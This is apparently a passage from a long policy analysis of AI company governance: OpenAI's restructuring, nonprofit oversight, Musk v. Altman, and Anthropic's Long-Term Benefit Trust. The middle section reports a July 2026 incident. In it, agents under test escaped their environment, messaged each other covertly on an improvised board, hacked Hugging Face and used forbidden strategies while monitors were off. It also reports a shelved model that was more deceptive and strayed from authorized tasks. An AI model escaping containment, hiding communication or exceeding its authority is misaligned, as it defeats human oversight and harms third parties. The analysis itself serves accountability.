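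The nonprofit has a strong claim on the company's resources. OpenAI Group must give it the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the board could insist on having its own safety experts.

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward its mission, though the agreement doesn't list what the report must cover. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. The notice doesn't count as filed if it leaves out important facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at OpenAI's expense. He has no veto, so if he objected, he would have about three weeks to persuade the Foundation or ask a court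 to intervene.

The California agreement also covers matters that have little to do with safety. It opens by citing the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and it requires the same 21-day notice if the company wants to move its headquarters elsewhere. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the sale of Hershey partly to protect a town. An official who similarly wants to keep OpenAI's offices in California might hesitate to press the company hard over a risky model.

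### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

OpenAI argues that the mission gained money and a more stable company. In the September *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the restructuring would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required and give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. In the October announcement, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. He called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

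The financial part of this case is reasonable. A claim on profits above the caps would have paid nothing for years and might never have paid anything. The Foundation's shares already have a market value, which had risen to almost $200 billion by September 2026.

Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, though it describes the outcome as much better than the December 2024 plan. It argues that the public lost money unless the nonprofit's new stake is worth about as much as its old claim on above-cap profits. Transformer reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further, arguing that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. At the October 2025 valuation, a stake that size would have been worth at least $120 billion more than the one it received.

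The two sides differ mainly over how likely OpenAI is to become extremely profitable. The real caps on investors' returns are unpublished, but suppose they would have let investors take $2 trillion in total. If OpenAI's lifetime profits come to $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $40 billion under the old terms and gets $520 billion under the new ones. If they come to $10 trillion, it would have received about $8 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the old terms would give the nonprofit more on average as long as the larger one had more than about an 8% chance. OpenAI's founders created the caps because they took the possibility of such large profits seriously.

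The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lost upside it would restore.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC toward releasing models quickly. This risk will matter more later. The committee's members are also the Foundation's directors, and if the shares had risen ninefold by 2039, a long delay to an important model could cost the Foundation the warrant's entire value. For now, the Foundation's 26% stake probably influences them more.

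Some of the nonprofit's losses were not financial. Under the earlier deal, Microsoft would have lost access to new technology if OpenAI declared it had built AGI. Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI, and an independent panel has to verify such a declaration. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI can now use other suppliers more easily, which should reduce the leverage Microsoft had in November 2023. But OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

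### The word "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax filing. In OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Earlier versions had used the phrase "safe AI", so this was the first without any reference to safety.

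Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, thinks it shows that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, and that the change will make OpenAI's boards harder to hold to account. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it had said of its changes in wording that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

There are good reasons not to infer too much from the wording of a tax form. The nonprofit's legal duties come from its certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution" of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already defined the mission in the same way as the shorter wording. The deletion also came alongside a new rule that protects safety decisions from stockholders' interests, and that rule matters more than the deleted word.

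Ebrahim's concern applies more strongly to that rule. Directors who may consider only the mission need it to specify how much danger to accept. If it mentions only benefits to humanity, a director can defend a risky release by citing its benefits, and a court would struggle to find the director wrong.

The Charter fills part of the gap with a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to use the Charter's principles, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation and so doesn't legally bind it.

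Fewer people remarked on the loss of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had become hard to defend because OpenAI's investors had set a deadline for removing the limits on their profits.

### Who can enforce the mission

The attorneys general have the clearest right to go to court. They could already enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission, and they can now enforce the specific promises in the agreements. San Francisco's superior court hears disputes under the California agreement, and both sides must consent in writing to end that agreement.

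Some breaches would be easy to prove, such as a missing annual report or a failure to appoint a second independent director. It would be much harder to show that directors breached their duty by approving a model that later did harm, because the business judgment rule protects most careful decisions. The agreement requires OpenAI to pay for experts to review a proposed change of control, but not for experts to examine its everyday safety decisions, so the attorneys general would have to fund that work from their own budgets.

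A director of the nonprofit could sue fellow directors. The most plausible plaintiffs are Kolter and any second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, because those who sit on both boards would often be challenging decisions they took part in.

Stockholders of OpenAI Group need at least 2% of its stock to sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit, a stake worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation each hold enough to sue alone. The Foundation has little use for a lawsuit because it can dismiss the directors, and Microsoft would be more likely to complain about lost profits. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts haven't yet defined what balancing requires, so even a well-funded plaintiff couldn't be sure what it had to prove.

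Donors usually can't go to court over how a charity uses their money. Musk's lawsuit raised the possibility of an exception.

### Musk v. Altman

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had cut the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint to two by the time of the trial. He alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, by misusing money he gave for a particular charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched itself. He sought up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm. He also asked the court to restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organization and remove Altman and Brockman.

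Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out Musk's charitable trust claim in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her as writing that the evidence was unclear. Musk said he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and weren't specific enough to create a trust, and that he had sued too late.

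The jurors decided the case on that last point. After three weeks of testimony, they took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had missed the deadline for suing. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI had argued that the time limit had started running by 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary, because Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The limit for the trust claim was three years, and he sued in August 2024, so that claim would have been on time if the jurors had accepted his date.

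The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, according to The Decoder (2026).

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding "substantive," saying it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. Savitt's description goes further than the verdict form. The jurors decided when the time for suing had run out, which did not depend on whether OpenAI had kept its promises to Musk.

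Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, but the judge suggested that he would have difficulty, Fortune (2026) reported. Even if he won, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a decision on the questions the jury never reached. In July he won an order that could revive his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition, so they wouldn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

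It therefore remains open whether a donor's conditions can bind a charity like OpenAI, and whether OpenAI's move toward profit broke them. The verdict doesn't prevent the attorneys general from acting against OpenAI, because they weren't parties to the case and have reserved their rights.

The outcome suggests that donors are poorly placed to stop gradual change. In 2019 the nonprofit had full control of its subsidiary and a claim on its largest profits, so a donor who sued then might have lost because little harm had yet occurred, and by 2024 it was too late. Attorneys general are better placed because OpenAI must now notify them before it makes its next major change.

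### What a stock-market listing could change

Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidential draft papers for a listing in June 2026 but said that "it may be a while". Altman had earlier called a listing the "most likely path", given how much capital the company needs. Later in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as the reason, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) adds that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and are still waiting to cash out. Both reasons may be true, but because waiting might also bring a better price, the delay is weak evidence that safety took priority.

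If the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, new stockholders cannot appoint any directors, however much stock they buy. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contractual powers will survive a listing. The Foundation's board can refuse any change to the Foundation's rights, so a loss of control would require the board's consent and notice to the attorneys general.

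Selling new shares to raise money would still weaken the Foundation's control slightly. If its stake fell from 26% to 20%, the share of other stockholders needed to remove a director over its objection would drop from about 90% to 83%. The Foundation's stake of almost $200 billion in a company valued at $852 billion suggests that its share had already fallen below 25% by 2026.

A stock market listing would also cut the stake a shareholder needs to sue over how OpenAI balances profit and public benefit from about $17 billion to $2 million, an amount that a group concerned about safety could afford.

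The effect on investors' bargaining power is harder to predict. In 2024 a few investors could make $6.6 billion depend on a new corporate structure, which thousands of people buying shares on an exchange can't do. But those shareholders can sell, and a falling share price would hurt the staff whose pay depends on it. Managers would also face the kind of pressure to meet forecasts that Caskey and Ozel studied.

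Publishing the SSC's contract would settle how much the nonprofit is entitled to control, but not whether that control can withstand the need for capital. The 2025 restructuring doesn't settle that either, because two attorneys general were negotiating to protect the mission. A better test would be a later funding round in which investors asked for a weaker committee, the Foundation refused, and OpenAI raised the money anyway. If the Foundation agreed instead, it would have to tell California's attorney general before the change took effect, and he would have to decide whether to fight it in court.

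## Are the retained powers used? The OpenAI Foundation's first year

The OpenAI Foundation's most direct protection against a dangerous release is its Safety and Security Committee's (SSC) right to hold back a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also held up other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. The coalition Not For Private Gain called this encouraging.

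Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but outsiders can't judge it well because nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The committee existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so one or both delays may have happened before then.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers have little reason to resist a three-day delay while someone finishes a report. If they accepted a three-month delay that let a competitor release first, that would be stronger evidence of the committee's power. Even a weak committee would meet no resistance if it asked only for what managers would readily grant.

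OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, explains how decisions reach the SSC. OpenAI's leadership appoints some of the company's leaders to a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The SSC can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the SSC as having the final say on releases.

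The SSC therefore has final authority, but it depends on executives for most of what it knows. This works reasonably well for a launch, which has a date and test results, but less well for a danger that appears inside the company months before anyone plans a release.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. Employees had several earlier chances to stop the tests.

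The agents had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. According to *Not For Private Gain*, one OpenAI team noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their significance. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

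On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend.

OpenAI seems to have resumed the tests because it thought it had repaired the fault. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first saw even the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later recognized that the models had been using forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks. How the company classifies a problem affects who hears about it, because engineers can patch a security flaw without involving the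 board, whereas a model that evades its controls raises the question of whether to keep training it.

OpenAI had also given its internal tests less protection than its products. It wrote in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports the delay before OpenAI informed the company.

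### Whether anyone told the committee

OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. If the leaders handling the response in July didn't know about the earlier signs, the committee probably didn't either, since it relies on leaders for information. In that case, the committee never considered whether to stop the tests, so nobody overruled it or ignored its veto.

That also makes it hard to show that OpenAI broke its restructuring agreements. Because of the incident, Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety and security decisions. But the rule applies to directors, and on-call staff made the 27 June decision. No published evidence shows that the staff kept the tests running to save money. A stronger criticism of the directors is that they should have made sure such alerts reached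 them.

After the incident, a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said that OpenAI was reviewing it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This was awkward for the committee, because a full review would have to examine what the committee itself had known and whether it should have asked for more.

In a 37-page technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. The report has sections on security, model behavior and planned actions, including a stronger incident-response process, but none on the board's role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without that, readers can't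 tell whether the people on call thought the risk was small, lacked the authority to stop the tests, or worried about delaying a model.

The outside investigation instead examined how the agents behaved and cooperated. Two employees of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

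The bigger limitation is the period OpenAI asked the investigators to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the sighting in late May and the days when OpenAI hadn't yet realized that its models were responsible.

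A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes. An investigator with that access could have interviewed the people on call and read what they sent to their managers. The board could have commissioned such an inquiry itself, since the restructuring agreements entitle the nonprofit to free help from the company.

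### Who caused the pauses

OpenAI made four costly decisions over the next few months. Nothing published so far credits the SSC with starting any of them.

| Decision | OpenAI's reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| August pause in some training | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Its largest training run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement |
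| September pause in training and evaluation | A research model had gained limited internet access | Eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | It failed the company's standards in alignment tests | A planned October release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| November rules | The Hugging Face attack showed that isolated test environments weren't enough | More safeguards and slower releases |

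In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported the first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked it to the attack and to Astra's possible "Critical" rating, the highest danger level in the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own policy therefore called for at least part of this pause.

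Regulators probably did not directly cause the August pause, since California's investigation became public in September and the Federal Trade Commission sent its demands in October. Public alarm is a more plausible cause, because the attack had been in the news for four weeks and executives at other AI companies were asking for details.

The pause was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Not For Private Gain notes that the company had by then rated Astra as Critical but had not added the promised standards for Critical models to its framework. The coalition describes the safeguards OpenAI used for Astra as improvised. If the SSC has the final say on releases, it must have allowed this one. That would be its most important known decision, but the public has not seen its reasons.

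Before the September pause, OpenAI's employees were putting pressure on the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. In November 2023 employees had used their leverage to defeat a board that said it was defending the mission, but three years later many were pressing managers to consider slowing down. This supports the point that superstakeholders don't always push toward profit.

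OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the pause, though no public evidence shows that it influenced the decision. The company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing training may have freed some computers to serve customers, which would have made the pause less of a sacrifice. OpenAI's stated reason, that another model had reached the internet, is enough to explain a pause.

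OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that it will give up revenue for safety, because the company had planned to release the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. But commercial caution might have led to the same decision, because a deceptive model could also embarrass the company and drive away customers.

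The account suggests that managers withdrew the model because of their own tests. But they may have expected the SSC to refuse it and withdrawn it first, in which case the veto worked even though the committee didn't use it. Outsiders could tell which happened only if they knew what the committee had said about earlier models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set rules for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

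In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further in principle, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain advanced training runs. These changes are substantial and directly address the failures of May to July. By November the company also faced the FTC's demands and a lawsuit from a group of states, so it had legal as well as technical reasons to tighten its rules.

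Managers can usually relax rules they wrote. The SSC could prevent that by formally requiring the most important rules, such as the ban on live internet access, so that managers would need its consent to drop them. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee has done this.

The company has also said its pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now wants developers to agree on limits that would apply to all of them. This is consistent with sincere concern about safety, but it also suggests OpenAI doesn't expect to keep holding back alone.

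### The directors and their other interests

*OpenAI Report Card* found in October 2026 that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, the two independent directors would need at least four of those nine to vote with them to dismiss anyone from the company's board. Those four would be voting to remove a fellow company director or themselves.

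Paul Christiano became the second independent director on 9 September, several weeks before the deadline in the restructuring agreements, and also joined the SSC. While at OpenAI, he helped to develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

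*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests that public relations influenced its timing. Both may be true, but a company looking only for good publicity could have found someone less critical. Christiano has the expertise to question a technical report, and he could embarrass OpenAI by resigning in protest. However, he can't outvote the other directors, and he was appointed after the August pause and the release of Astra.

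The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. A customer might want safer products, but might also want the newest model quickly and on good terms.

Other directors have more direct financial interests. About two months after the restructuring agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. In total, he has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

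Suppose a director owns $50 million of shares in a supplier, and a large order from OpenAI raises the shares' value by 10%. The director gains $5 million, but could lose it if a long training pause led OpenAI to buy less. That director might still vote for the pause, and might not take part in decisions about the supplier. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so the public can't check whether it would keep the director out of those decisions. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings.

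OpenAI's agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. The board meets this requirement under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works there. Not For Private Gain says the company may be violating the requirement because most directors have business ties that could affect their judgment. That complaint would be hard to press in court, since the agreements let the board itself decide whether such ties matter.

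### A rich foundation with few overseers

The Foundation has far more money than it needs to supervise the company. Most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, which was worth almost $200 billion in September. The coalition Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify because a fall in the company's value would shrink that wealth, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But paying 20 experts $500,000 a year each to supervise the company would cost only $10 million, 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation plans to spend within a year.

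The OpenAI Foundation has hired mainly for its charitable work. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads its program on resilience to AI's risks, and Jacob Trefethen leads its life sciences program. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Its home page presents three grant programs and doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

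Taylor described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, and the company is the sensible place to do that research. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to TechYes (2026). But they report to the managers the SSC is supposed to check. A few part-time directors can't read everything 200 people produce, so they need someone to tell them which alerts deserve attention.

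Even the grantmaking has been slow for a foundation of this size. The planned $1 billion is about 0.5% of the stake's value in September. An American private foundation would normally have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million, so the plan is still a large increase.

Without its own staff, the SSC relies on employees to speak up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was already leaving when the attack took place. In the fall, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC. They said the company's handling of their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Korbak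 had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute, and they deny leaking to the press. Whether or not the firings were fair, the SSC will hear less about future warning signs if employees are unsure what they may say. The committee could give them a confidential way to contact its members without going through the company's managers.

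### Two safety policies

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
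| Models it covers | The most dangerous models during development as well as after release | Mostly models released to outsiders, with some internal uses |
| Models at the highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Do not release unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it necessary and feasible | OpenAI may seek outside advice |
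| Role of the SSC | Can review decisions, which the board can reverse | Sees important changes to the policy |
| Legal force | Mainly a voluntary policy | Violations can bring penalties under SB 53 |

Not For Private Gain is only partly fair in calling the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one. The newer policy applies to much smaller disasters and adds manipulation of the public as a category of risk. The older policy's promise of outside testing also has so many conditions that OpenAI could skip the testing without breaking that promise. According to OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the newer document refers readers to it for details of how the company approves releases.

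The coalition is right about the more important difference, however. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model in an internal test, where the newer policy is weakest. That policy covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around the company's oversight. Constantin similarly questions whether Europe's reporting rules apply to the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development, appears only in the policy that is harder to enforce.

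The older policy is also out of date and doesn't mention the Foundation or the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year but did not update it between April 2025 and early September 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the policy in response to the attack and Astra's capabilities.

### What the scorecards can establish

In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, "presumed compliant" on eight, potentially noncompliant on three and partly compliant on one. It couldn't determine compliance on another. The remaining two were not yet due, and Christiano's appointment soon fulfilled one of them.

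The eight presumptions reflect the terms of the agreements more than OpenAI's conduct. They cover commitments such as the SSC's approval right, the directors' yearly training and the company's regular meetings with the attorneys general. The coalition presumed that OpenAI was complying because it had seen no sign of a violation, but much of the evidence is private. The score would therefore be the same whether OpenAI was meeting all eight commitments or neglecting several.

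*OpenAI Report Card* is harsher. It concludes that the company "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the attack. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says that the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

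The company's first annual report on its mission could have settled some of these disputes. The restructuring agreements imply that it was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had not seen it by early September, and it appears not to have come out by early December.

California's attorney general also doesn't appear to have announced any result from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that became public in early September. Three months is a short time for a case this technical, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way.

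### Disclosures that would settle the matter

The most useful disclosure would be a record of every time the SSC and the company's managers initially disagreed about a model, showing what each side wanted, how long any delay lasted and what it cost the company. OpenAI could leave out technical details and still publish the dates. If the two delays Kolter described each lasted a few days, they are evidence that the committee reviews the material it receives, while a two-month delay over the chief executive's objection would be strong evidence that its veto constrains management.

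OpenAI should also publish what the SSC learned about the agents' behavior between 12 May and 21 July, and when. If the committee heard about the 27 June alert and let the tests continue, its judgment was at fault. If it didn't hear about the alert, the company needs a rule about which alerts must go to the committee. A similar record for August and September would show whether managers needed the committee's approval to restart training or only told it afterward.

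The contract that gives the committee its approval right would show whether the veto covers internal tests and training or only releases, but it has not been published. If the veto covers only releases, the committee had no power to stop the tests that led to the attack, even if someone had warned it in time. Not For Private Gain also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

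OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. Their work would strengthen the Foundation most if they reported to the SSC as well as to managers, because the committee would then have technical advice that doesn't depend on the people it oversees.

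## Does a trust that can be overruled protect the mission? Anthropic

OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a model's release through its safety committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has less direct power. Its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, and the board supervises the managers who decide what to release. The trust has no claim on the profits, but it serves much the same purpose as a controlling nonprofit because investors can't choose most of the board. But under Anthropic's rules, others can overrule or end the trust, and the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 changed who can do so.

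### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

If stockholders elect all the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), directors risk losing their seats by favoring the public but not by favoring profit. In 2023 Morley and colleagues presented the trust, which would elect a gradually growing number of directors, as Anthropic's main addition to the PBC form. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company.

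The trust's influence grew slowly. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, points out that its appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. That majority lasted seven weeks at most, until the May resignation left one of the trust's seats empty.

The trust has five trustee seats. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing another trustee and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely.

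The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a trustee deciding whether to delay a model would not lose money if the share price fell. Each of the seven co-founders in the voting arrangement, by contrast, owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on the second, which cut the value of each founder's holding by about $5.4 billion.

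### How the trust could stop a release

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. These descriptions can both be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. According to loops, the company must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees time to act. The trustees also receive reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before it is released.

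Suppose the trustees read such a report and conclude that the release should wait. They first have to persuade their directors. If the directors disagree, the trustees could replace them, but if the launch is ten days away and finding new directors takes a month, the model will already be out. The power to replace directors is better suited to correcting a board that has gradually stopped asking about safety than to stopping a single dangerous launch.

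The trust also lacks the final say over one of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for a "designated" seat and let employees decide. The committee can also reject the trust's attempt to dismiss that director and let employees decide, if the trust doesn't allege misconduct.

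Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can challenge the trust. She can't reject a nominee alone, though, and the committee may never reject one if its other members side with the trust.

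If the trust and the founders disagreed completely, each side could fill three seats, and the employees might decide the seventh. The employees are superstakeholders, so they could have both the power and a financial reason to resist costly caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave. 凤凰网's summary suggests that Anthropic has formalized this kind of influence. A ballot, particularly a secret one, could still be better than threats to resign, because employees could vote for caution without worrying about which colleagues were about to leave.

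### The five share classes

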